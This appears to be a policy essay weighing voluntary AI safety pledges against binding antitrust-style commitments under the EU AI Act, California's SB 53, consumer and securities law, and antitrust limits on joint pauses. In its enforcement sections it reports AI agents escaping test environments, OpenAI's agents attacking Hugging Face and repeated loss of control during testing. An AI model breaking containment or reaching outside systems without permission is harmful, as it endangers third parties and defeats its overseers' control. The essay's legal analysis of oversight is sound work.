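The scores depend on what companies chose to publish, though only one of the eight promises was about publishing. A company would have scored zero for guarding its weights well without saying so, perhaps for good security reasons, and full marks for publishing an impressive policy that it ignored. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have kept its promises without leaving public evidence. They used no leaks, news reports or outside research, which was fair to the companies but left out the sources most likely to reveal a broken promise.

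Companies also received points in doubtful cases. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its services prevents the detection of some abuse. An authority enforcing a commitment would have had to decide whether working with those organisations was enough.

The Commission's researchers could question the companies and their rivals, whereas Wang and colleagues had only the AI companies' published documents. That evidence doesn't show that AI companies kept about half of their promises, and the figure shouldn't be compared with the five in six for EU commitments.

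We also cannot tell how much of the good behaviour the pledges caused. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, but they may have done so anyway because it helps sell the models. To find out whether a pledge changed anything, a researcher would need to know what the company was doing before it signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a pledge, setting out what they did about each promise and whether it was new.

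It is easier to tell whether companies kept the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Sixteen companies signed originally and four joined later. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty had published a framework and eight had not. Some of those eight were no longer building frontier models, but none had made its promise conditional on continuing to build them.

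Sixty per cent of the signatories had done the simplest thing they promised. SaferAI's scores, which are newer than those of Wang and colleagues but are also based on documents, suggest that many of these companies committed to little.

About a hundred experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026. The report counted twelve companies that had published or updated a framework during 2025. It also noted that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, and that evidence of how well they worked in practice was limited.

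The September 2026 accord will soon produce a similar count, of the companies that have hired an auditor. Even if all six have done so by January, that would show only that they carried out one promise. A better measure of effectiveness would be how often the companies' models get into outside systems without permission, which the companies promised to prevent. A company could lower that number by looking less hard for such incidents, so an auditor would have to check the search as well as the count.

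## Laws that can make an AI safety pledge binding

The accord gives nobody the power to make any of its six signatories hire an auditor if it still has none in January. But laws can turn some AI promises into legal duties. The EU's AI Act has a provision that closely resembles the antitrust commitment decision, while American states mostly pursue companies that break their own published rules or mislead the public.

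### The AI Act's commitment decision

The AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning roughly that the models are capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, these companies must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report incidents and protect their models from cyberattacks.

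The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request that a developer comply with its basic duties, reduce a specific risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can request that a developer reduce a risk only after it has evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern". It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before making a request. If the developer offers commitments during those talks that would reduce a systemic risk, Article 93(3) lets the Commission make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

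Suppose a company's AI agents escape from a test environment and the Commission opens such a dialogue. The company could offer to have outside experts attack the environment before each large training run, and to postpone the run if they find a way out. It would have the same motive as a company in an antitrust case, because the Commission could otherwise seek a recall. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for these cases, also lets the Commission keep a model off the market during an investigation if the case is urgent.

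Line by line, the two kinds of commitment decision compare as follows:

| | Antitrust: Article 9 of Regulation 1/2003 | AI: Article 93(3) of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What comes first | A preliminary assessment of the competition concerns | A structured dialogue |
| What the commitments must do | Meet the Commission's concerns | Reduce a systemic risk in the EU |
| Market test | At least a month for comments | None required |
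| Trustee | Not in the article, but companies often offer one | Not in the article, but the Commission can appoint its own experts to evaluate a model |
| Fixed term | Optional | Not mentioned |
| Grounds for reopening | Changed facts, a breach, or misleading information | The same three in substance, plus measures that prove ineffective |
| Fine for a breach | Up to 10 per cent of turnover | Uncertain; fines under the Act reach 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

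The lack of a market test is a weakness. The closest substitute is a rule for downstream providers, companies that build products on someone else's model. If a downstream provider's complaint led the Commission to open a case that could end in a fine, the Commission must hear the provider's views before closing the case. Security researchers have no such right, though they would be most likely to notice a flaw in a promised safeguard. Neither text bars the Commission from asking them.

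The Commission could monitor AI safety pledges better than it monitors antitrust commitments. In the Microsoft case it lost its trustee because no law let it hand its investigative powers to an outsider. Article 92 of the AI Act now lets it do so to evaluate AI models. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, source code and anything else the company's employees can reach, and can make the company switch off logs that would show what the evaluators were trying. It picks the experts itself, after considering their contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The company can object to an expert but, unlike with an antitrust trustee, it does not nominate the candidates.

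The extra ground for reopening is also useful because Article 9 does not let the Commission reopen a case just because a commitment turned out too weak. Rambus, for example, kept its promise to cap royalties, yet prices fell less than expected. AI developers and regulators are still learning which safeguards work, so they will probably often agree to commitments that turn out too weak. However, the provision covers only the reopening of proceedings that could lead to a fine, and does not explain how a company could get a commitment changed or ended.

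### Can the Commission fine a company that breaks one?

The Commission may not be able to fine an AI company simply for breaking a binding commitment. The European Commission's *Article 101* lists four things for which it can fine a developer that acts intentionally or negligently:

- infringing the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failing to provide information, or providing false information;
- failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
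- failing to give access to a model for an evaluation.

A broken commitment is not on the list, whereas the antitrust regulation names it explicitly.

The Commission could argue that a binding commitment counts as a "measure requested under Article 93". Its procedural regulation gives this some support, because it refers to "measures requested pursuant to Article 93(3)", and Article 93(3) covers only commitments. But the same sentence of the regulation lists binding commitments separately, which suggests they are something different. A company would also point out that it had offered the measure without being asked.

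The Commission could also argue that a company that breaks its commitment has failed in its general duty to reduce systemic risk. This argument is legally safer, but the Commission would have to prove an infringement, which a commitment decision is supposed to make unnecessary. Alternatively, it could reopen the case, formally request the measures the company had promised, and fine the company if it refused, which would in effect give the company a second chance.

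Even if the Commission can impose the full fine, the fine is smaller than in antitrust. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion instead of €5 billion. To deter the company in the earlier example, which gained €1 billion by skipping safety tests, the chance of punishment would have to rise from just over 20 per cent to about 67 per cent. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which could keep pressure on a company that continued to break its promise, but it sets no amount.

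### First steps under the new powers

The duties on developers have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's powers include evaluating models before release. The procedural regulation followed on 10 August.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models pose systemic risk had to answer additional questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not say which companies had received them.

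When a journalist asked in September about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that AI developers should get their house in order and that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). None of these steps involved a commitment under Article 93(3).

The Commission may struggle to do much more than this at once. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks to study one question at one company. That shortage of staff gives the Commission a reason to accept commitments, as it does in antitrust, but somebody would then have to monitor them. The Commission could refuse any offer that did not include a trustee,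 paid by the company, to do the monitoring.

### What signing the Code of Practice changes

The Commission and the member states have confirmed that the EU's Code of Practice is an adequate voluntary tool for showing compliance with the AI Act. Signing the code does not legally bind a company to follow it. The Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs, so one that declines must show compliance another way.

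Signing can still have legal consequences. If a signatory took three weeks to report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, when the code allows two days, the Commission could not fine it for breaking the code. But the company would have trouble arguing that it had met the Act's duty to report incidents. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. The article that requires this does not specify whether the commitments raise or lower the amount, though a company that had kept them would presumably ask for a reduction.

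### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) lets AI developers write their own safety rules and then requires them to follow those rules. The law applies in full to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, according to Fortune (2026). Each must publish a safety framework covering catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins. Anthropic used the same figures in its draft federal bill.

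The company must review its framework every year, according to the law firm ZwillGen. National Law Review reports that developers have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It adds that every three months, the largest developers must also send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries matter because several of this year's incidents happened inside companies, before any customer had the model.

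A large developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following its framework. The text on Counsel Stack exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Microsoft wrongly reported in 2011 that it was still showing its browser screen. Under this rule, a company in that position would have to show that it had good grounds for believing its report.

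California's attorney general enforces SB 53 by suing for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for missing reports and false statements. But the law doesn't make a company keep promises outside its framework, such as the accord's promise to hire an auditor. A signatory could make that promise binding today by adding it to its framework. It could delete the promise later, but until then the state could penalise it for having no auditor.

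### The allegations against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety policies, has repeatedly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The first accusation, in February 2026, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI denied breaking the law and called the wording of its own framework "ambiguous", according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). If a court accepted that defence, a company could escape liability by wording its framework unclearly. The French competition authority refused to let Google escape liability this way when Google asked its trustee what its own promises meant.

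The September accusation is easier to check. In May OpenAI had published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the framework commits OpenAI to assess every new model in four categories and give it a risk tier from one to three in each. The categories are cyber offence, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full version in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the accompanying safety reports gave any tiers.

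OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it had complied. It had tested the models under its older Preparedness Framework and published the results, and it said the new document explained how its existing practices fit the regulations. That answers part of the complaint, but the Midas Project replied that the older framework does not assess loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, in which case the dispute would be about whether it had promised to publish them.

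The possible fines are small for a company of OpenAI's size. The maximum would be $3 million if each of the three releases counted as one violation, or $12 million if each of the twelve missing tiers counted separately. Fortune noted in August that OpenAI has asked for rules that go beyond reporting.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November after its agents broke into Hugging Face. He brought the case under the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, and the complaint's heading does not list SB 53 among the grounds. That may be because SB 53 offers capped penalties, whereas Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

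### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles SB 53. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (New York State Senate). Large developers will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and can face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). California's usual reporting deadline is 15 days. The New York act also includes a section on rulemaking, so officials can add detail without waiting for the legislature (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

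Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time as New York's law, will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The other two states have no such requirement. The accord's signatories have therefore promised to hire auditors about a year before Illinois will require audits. A signatory could use 2027 to find out what an auditor can test, but could also use it to get a narrow kind of audit accepted as normal.

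### When a broken promise becomes a deceptive practice

Older consumer protection laws can apply to a promise that no AI statute covers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

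That test fits privacy promises well. Someone who joins Facebook because it promises to protect their data is harmed if it doesn't. The test fits AI safety pledges less well, because they mainly protect people who may never use the product. A company could argue that few customers choose a chatbot because its maker has hired an auditor. That argument is weaker for business customers, who may ask about safety before they let an AI agent into their systems.

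The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It has to obtain an order against the company and then catch it breaking that order, as it did with Facebook. An AI company not under such an order could therefore break one promise at fairly little financial cost.

State attorneys general don't always have to wait for a second offence. California Attorney General Bonta's suit against OpenAI relies heavily on what the company told the public. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured people that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". According to the complaint, hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of this only when Hugging Face told it. The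 complaint also says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has ruled on the allegations. Much may depend on how specific OpenAI's assurances were, because a judge can more easily find a statement false if it describes a particular control than if it refers only to "appropriate safeguards". The nuisance claim avoids this difficulty because it alleges that OpenAI's conduct endangers the public, regardless of what the company promised.

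California can seek up to $2,500 for each violation of its unfair competition law. Courts can count violations by the number of people misled, so the total could be large for OpenAI, which has many users in the state. Florida's equivalent law allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI in June, alleging misrepresentations about ChatGPT. By mid-November at least eight states were suing the company over the chatbot, according to Boone. Those suits are mostly about harm to users, so they will not settle whether a pledge about testing or containment is enforceable.

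Private groups are suing under the same Californian law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies, so it covers every signatory of the accord except Nvidia. Three other organisations joined the suit, including the consumer group Public Citizen. The plaintiffs seek a court order rather than damages, and base their case largely on the companies' own warnings about catastrophe. As private plaintiffs under this law, they must also show that they lost money or property.

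### What OpenAI promised in order to restructure

In AI safety, the closest equivalent to an antitrust commitment is OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must consider a stated public purpose. The attorneys general supervise charities and could have sued to stop the plan. In October 2025 they let it proceed after OpenAI accepted conditions.

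One condition concerned a safety and security committee that reviews each model. The committee can order safeguards, and it can stop a release even if the company's ordinary rules would allow it. OpenAI agreed to this condition because it wanted something the two officials could obstruct. The September 2026 accord contains no comparable power to hold back a model.

Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico report, calls the Californian agreement binding. The agreement has no published scale of fines like the EU's, so an attorney general who thought OpenAI had broken it would have to ask a court to act. Bonta began investigating the Hugging Face breach in September, but his November suit does not list the agreement among its legal grounds. The complaint accuses OpenAI of refusing to hand over detailed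 information about its incidents. A monitoring trustee who reported to both attorneys general might already have had that information.

Another limitation is that the committee belongs to OpenAI. It can stop a dangerous release, but the attorneys general cannot make it do so merely because they disagree with its decision.

### DeepSeek's warnings in Italy

Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, has made an AI company's promises binding. In June 2025 it began investigating whether DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, adequately warned users that its chatbot could produce false information. DeepSeek offered to make the warnings clearer and more prominent, including in Italian. The authority announced in January 2026 that it had accepted the commitments and closed the case without finding an infringement.

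If DeepSeek breaks its commitments, the authority can fine it up to €10 million and reopen the case. Anyone who speaks Italian can check whether DeepSeek displays the warning, so the authority needs a trustee much less. The case shows that a national authority can use an ordinary commitment procedure on a foreign AI company without waiting for a special law. But the procedure worked because consumer law already required DeepSeek not to mislead its users. The authority could not have used it to make DeepSeek secure its model weights or test whether its models help with biological weapons, unless the company had misled consumers about them.

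### Statements to investors

A company that sells shares to the public must describe its business and its risks in a registration statement. If the document contains a materially false or misleading statement, people who bought the shares can sue the company under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 without proving that it intended to deceive them.

In simplified form, each investor can recover the price they paid, up to the offering price, minus what the share was worth when they sued. Suppose a company sells 100 million shares at $100 each, and says in its registration statement that it tests every model before its staff use it. Investors then learn that the company had stopped doing this before the sale, and the shares fall to $80. If the false statement caused the whole fall, the company would owe $2 billion. The most it could owe is the $10 billion it raised.

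In its amended registration statement of 10 November 2026, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund. It also stated that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it had relied on what it expected of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

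Anthropic therefore has to be careful about how it describes its safety policy to investors. METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That disagreement doesn't make the filing false, because a company is not liable just for an honest opinion that turns out to be wrong. But it can be liable if omitting facts makes its opinion misleading, so investors could ask what Anthropic had observed in its current models by November.

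The Securities and Exchange Commission polices these disclosures. In 2019 Facebook paid the agency $100 million for telling investors that somebody might misuse its users' data, when the company had known for more than two years that Cambridge Analytica had done so. An AI company could make the same mistake by warning that its models could escape from a test environment after they had already escaped.

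Securities law, however, protects investors, and a company can comply with it by disclosing the risk. If Anthropic tells investors that it may weaken its safety policy at any time, it has not misled them when it later does so. The law also compensates investors only for a fall in the share price. If a company broke a safety promise and its shares rose because it had beaten a rival to market, its investors would have no loss to recover.

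Only deceptive-practice law can easily be applied to the accord as it stands. For most of the other laws to apply, a company would first have to repeat its promise to a regulator, in its framework, or to investors.

| Route | What makes the promise a duty | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 93(3) | The Commission accepts the company's offer by decision | The Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if a breach is finable at all | No reported commitments |
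| AI Act duties, with the Code of Practice | The Act itself; the code is a way to show compliance | The Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Requests for information since August |
| California's SB 53 | The company puts the promise in its framework | The state attorney general | $1 million per violation | Allegations against OpenAI, which denies them |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | State law requires frameworks and, in Illinois, audits from 2028 | State authorities | In New York, $1 million for a first violation | Neither is in force until January 2027 |
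| Deceptive-practice law | The company's statements mislead the public | The FTC, state attorneys general and some private plaintiffs | $2,500 per violation in California and $10,000 in Florida, plus court orders | California's suit over the Hugging Face breach |
| OpenAI's 2025 conditions | OpenAI accepted them in order to restructure | The attorneys general of Delaware and California | No fixed fine; a court could order compliance | Bonta's investigation of OpenAI |
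| Italian consumer law | The authority accepts the company's offer by decision | Italy's competition authority | €10 million | DeepSeek's warnings |
| Securities law | The company makes a false or misleading statement to investors | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission | For a share offering, up to the amount raised in investors' claims | Facebook's $100 million settlement in 2019, over data misuse |

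## Where the comparison with competition law holds and where it fails

When a government decides whether to rely on an AI pledge that no law makes binding, the antitrust record offers it an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies tend to keep negotiated promises that have four supports: a fallback, clear terms, a monitor and a penalty for breach.
2. AI safety pledges lack most of these supports.
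3. AI pledges resemble antitrust commitments closely enough for the same lesson to apply.
4. Governments and the public should therefore not rely on AI pledges until someone supplies the missing supports.

Here, relying on a pledge means skipping a precaution one would otherwise take. For example, a government relies on a company's promise to guard its model weights if it skips an inspection because of that promise, but not if it welcomes the promise and inspects anyway.

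The second premise is the easiest to defend. The September 2026 accord has some dates and a monitor of sorts, but Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies may define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The newer Dumfries House Principles, ten in all, are no easier to check. The signatories, who include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, promise "a human-centred approach" to AI (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*), which an outsider could hardly test. The main exceptions are promises that a law already covers, such as those in a safety framework published under California's SB 53.

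### Do the four supports make companies keep their promises?

The best-known failures fit the first premise. Microsoft had no outside monitor when it dropped its browser choice screen, Google's promises to French publishers used vague terms, and the ban on retaliation by Live Nation was hard to police. But it is easy to find a missing support once a promise has failed, so a fairer test would also look for promises that lacked a support and held anyway.

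Companies don't always need all four supports. The remedies for Motorola, ARA and AB InBev worked without a trustee, perhaps because other firms could see a changed contract, a sale or a new label. However, the Commission had ordered those remedies, so they were not promises. OpenAI held back its largest training run in August, although its framework included no fine of its own.

A bigger problem is that every EU commitment decision comes with the same maximum fine and the same power to reopen the case. Researchers have no commitment decisions without those powers for comparison, so they can't determine from the high rate of implementation how much the powers contributed.

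Voluntary AI pledges most closely resemble the informal undertakings that the European Commission accepted before 2004. Stones (2019), in *Commitment Decisions in EU Competition Enforcement*, recalls that the Commission closed some cases in return for such undertakings, as it did with IBM in 1984. If a dominant company broke its undertaking, the Commission could not fine it for the breach and had to begin infringement proceedings. Stones still considers these undertakings powerful. That suggests a credible threat of enforcement can go far towards making a commitment effective, even without a special penalty for breaking it. This weakens the case for relying on AI pledges, which most obviously lack such a threat.

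The premise also covers only whether companies keep their promises. The Commission's 2025 study found that a company can carry out a commitment in full without the commitment fully achieving its aim. Anyone relying on an AI pledge also needs the promised measures to be good enough.

The first premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. A fallback gives a company a reason to make a demanding promise and keep it. A monitor matters most when outsiders can't see what the company does. Even all four supports together don't guarantee that a company will keep its promise.

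### Five differences between AI pledges and antitrust commitments

The third premise faces more objections. One is that companies offer antitrust commitments when an authority suspects them of breaking existing law, whereas they make many AI pledges without any such suspicion. A company that promises to test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon has usually done nothing that an official could punish.

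That difference helps explain why the pledges are weak, but a binding promise doesn't have to begin with a suspected breach. Lufthansa and Live Nation made theirs to get mergers approved, and OpenAI accepted conditions so it could restructure.

Governments could also offer AI companies a reward. Representative Liccardo is introducing a bill under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would define the best safety practices for each category of risk. If a model met them, its developer would be protected from liability under state law for that category. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* opposes this kind of exchange, arguing that compliance with a federal scheme should not create immunity. People harmed by a model that met an inadequate standard could lose their claims. Permission to release a model might be a safer reward, because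 it would not affect those claims.

Another objection is that outsiders are less likely to notice a broken AI pledge. Rivals and customers often notice when a company breaks an antitrust commitment, and they have a reason to complain. If an AI company skips an internal test, outsiders may not know. According to California, Hugging Face alerted OpenAI that OpenAI's agents had attacked it. The comparison does fail here, but in a way that makes an unmonitored AI pledge less trustworthy than an unmonitored antitrust commitment.

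The same goes for harm that cannot be undone. Let S be what a government saves by relying on a pledge instead of checking for itself, H the harm it fears, and q the extra probability of that harm if it relies on the pledge. A government that weighs only expected costs should rely on the pledge if

q × H < S

Suppose that relying on the pledge saves €100 million. If the feared harm is €1 billion of overcharging, the government can accept an added risk of up to 10 per cent, or more when the company can repay customers. If the feared harm is a €500 billion catastrophe, the limit is 0.02 per cent, or one in 5,000. The antitrust record comes nowhere near showing that negotiated promises are that reliable. For the worst AI risks, a government would need controls that work before a release, even if companies had a good record of keeping their word.

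Another objection to the comparison is that competition authorities know markets better than AI regulators know frontier models. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock expect AI to be harder to regulate effectively than earlier emerging technologies. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* calls for new institutions that can evaluate frontier AI, which implies that existing ones are not enough.

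Like AI regulators, competition officials have often lacked technical knowledge, and they relied on outside experts in the Microsoft and Privacy Sandbox cases. AI regulators can do the same, though they have fewer experts to choose from. An official who can't judge a binding commitment can't judge a voluntary pledge either, so a lack of technical knowledge is no reason to prefer pledges, though it may let companies talk officials into accepting weak terms.

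Finally, AI changes a lot over the course of a five-year commitment. A commitment can be shorter, and the French case shows that general duties can cover a product that did not exist when the company accepted them. Delay in agreeing a commitment is harder to fix. Stones cites calculations that technology commitments were among the slowest to agree. One of the quickest commitments, in a case about electricity trade between Germany and Denmark, still took about six months after informal talks. OpenAI released a preview of one model, its full version and a successor in less time. A useful AI commitment would therefore have to cover whatever the company builds next, for instance by requiring certain tests before staff use any new model.

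The lack of witnesses and the scale of the possible harm are reasons to trust a voluntary pledge less than a binding one, and none of the other differences is a reason to trust it more. But because AI changes quickly and officials know little about it, binding commitments might not work well either.

### Bargaining in place of law

Commitment decisions also have critics within competition law, who worry that the Commission uses them too often. *Ten Years of Commitment Decisions Under Article 9 of Regulation 1/2003* by Wils examines how far such concerns are justified.

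Mariniello (2014), in *Commitments or prohibition?*, argued that the Commission has less incentive to build a robust case for a commitment decision because courts are unlikely to review it. Commitment decisions also set no legal precedent, which matters most in new areas such as digital goods, where a company may struggle to tell whether its conduct is illegal. Mariniello wanted the Commission to publish its objections in full so that other companies could at least learn what it thought was wrong.

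Stones goes further and argues that commitment decisions let the Commission enforce competition policy without competition law. It can act "beyond the law" by objecting to conduct that no EU court has condemned. In the Rambus case, for example, Stones agrees with the Commission that companies should be honest about their patents while an industry body writes a standard, but finds no basis for its objection in earlier EU competition law. The Commission can also act "below the law", securing changes without meeting the demanding tests that courts set for condemning certain practices. Since *Alrosa*, it can accept commitments that go further than what it could have imposed.

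When a case settles, a company may change its business because of a legal theory that no judge has examined, and other companies have to guess whether the theory applies to them. In the Google search case, the Court of Justice ruled in 2024 on Google's treatment of rival shopping services only because settlement talks had failed ten years earlier. If the Commission had accepted Google's third offer, the law on that question might still be unclear.

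The critics' case has limits. Stones concedes that the Commission's use of commitments has done a great deal of good, and that they improved on the older informal deals by adding a clear legal basis, a market test and a penalty for breach. In 2019 he doubted that commitments were much faster than prohibition decisions, but the 2025 study found that they were much faster. He proposes that the EU courts automatically review every commitment decision. That would produce more case law, but it would also slow down a system that is already too slow for AI.

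### Would binding AI commitments delay general rules?

Whether the comparison holds probably depends on where the rules come from. EU competition law grew out of two short treaty articles, and judges worked out most of the detail case by case. The AI Act is longer, but it also leaves terms such as "systemic risk" for courts to interpret. If the Commission closed its first ten AI cases by accepting commitments under Article 93(3), the ten companies would know their obligations, but a smaller developer would have only ten company-specific agreements to read and no judgment explaining what the Act requires of everyone.

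The United States has no federal frontier AI statute for courts to interpret, so relying on commitments would prevent few court precedents. The risk is that signed promises would make Congress feel less need to legislate. The companies offered their 2023 promises to the White House as a stopgap until regulation arrived. More than three years later, Congress has not passed a law to replace them, though there are many other reasons for that.

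Individual deals don't always hold back general rules. Stones notes that in the 1990s the Commission attached conditions to its approval of agreements between telecoms network operators before the EU legislated to open their markets. Deals like these can show lawmakers which conditions are workable before they impose them on a whole industry.

A few terms would make delay less likely. An AI commitment should have an end date and give way to any stricter law. Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly demands that weak federal legislation not displace state laws on frontier AI. The authority should publish its concerns in full, as Mariniello proposed. Courts could automatically review only the first commitment decision on each new legal question, which would give other companies a judgment to follow without sending every case to court.

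### The case for voluntary pledges

Supporters of voluntary pledges can accept much of this criticism and still prefer pledges to binding rules. Duball described the accord as a sign that the US would stick to self-regulation for major AI developers. Londoño (2026) defended that approach in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He wrote that the accord charts a path towards a standard for self-regulation and is "in many ways a positive step", though it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

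Londoño argued in the Washington Examiner against rigid rules that could smother a fast-moving technology before people fully understand its benefits. Winter and Bullock describe a broader version of this view, which they associate with the libertarian writer Adam Thierer. In that version, government would only enforce existing laws and help industry regulate itself, for example through voluntary standards.

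Voluntary pledges have considerable advantages. Six companies agreed to outside audits while Congress was still debating its bills. If an audit requirement proves useless, the companies can change it faster than Congress can amend a statute. Anthropic's early testing schedule shows that even sensible people write bad requirements. A pledge also gives outsiders a commitment they can try to hold a company to, as California is trying to do with OpenAI's assurances.

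People learn from voluntary standards only if the results are public. Londoño seems to agree, because in August he criticised a testing framework that was voluntary and unpublished. The Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño* says such a framework "won't reassure anyone". The accord has the same weakness, since the signatories have not promised to publish their auditors' findings.

The case for pledges therefore justifies making them but gives little reason to rely on them. A pledge that leads a company to run one more test does some good even if nobody enforces it. But it does harm if officials drop a stronger precaution because of it. Whether they will is a key disagreement between people who welcome the accord and people who fear it. OpenAI's own blueprint says that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules.

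### When a joint pledge could break competition law

Competition law can also be an obstacle to AI pledges. A company that delays a model on its own for safety reasons normally has no antitrust problem, but rivals that agree to delay their models together may be restricting output, as oil companies would be if they agreed to pump less.

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They usually treat agreements between rivals to fix prices or limit output as illegal per se, meaning they don't consider the justification.

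Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applied these rules to a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers would pause work on similar models after one model failed a test for dangerous capabilities. The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause:

| Arrangement | How it would work | Antitrust risk in the US |
|---|---|---|
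| Voluntary pause | Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | The companies sign a contract to pause if a model fails a third party's tests | High; a court could treat it as illegal per se |
| Shared auditor | Each company contracts separately with the same auditor, which tells all of them to pause if one model fails | Significant, but the companies could argue for the rule of reason |
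| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None for complying with it |

The companies would have some arguments against the per se rule under the second and third arrangements. Courts sometimes decline to apply it to an unfamiliar kind of agreement, or in an industry that can't offer its product without some cooperation. Sports teams, for instance, have to agree on the rules of the game.

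Even under the rule of reason, safety may be a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, suggests that judges might be more receptive to a safety defence when the risks are catastrophic and fall on people outside the market, but doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years testing this.

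Felstead also points out that a joint pause is more likely to hold if the companies commit to it firmly, notify one another, verify compliance and punish anyone who defects. Those same features make it easier to prove that an illegal agreement exists. The lesson of two decades of antitrust commitments is to add a monitor and a penalty, but if rivals add them to a private slowdown pact, both could be used as evidence against them.

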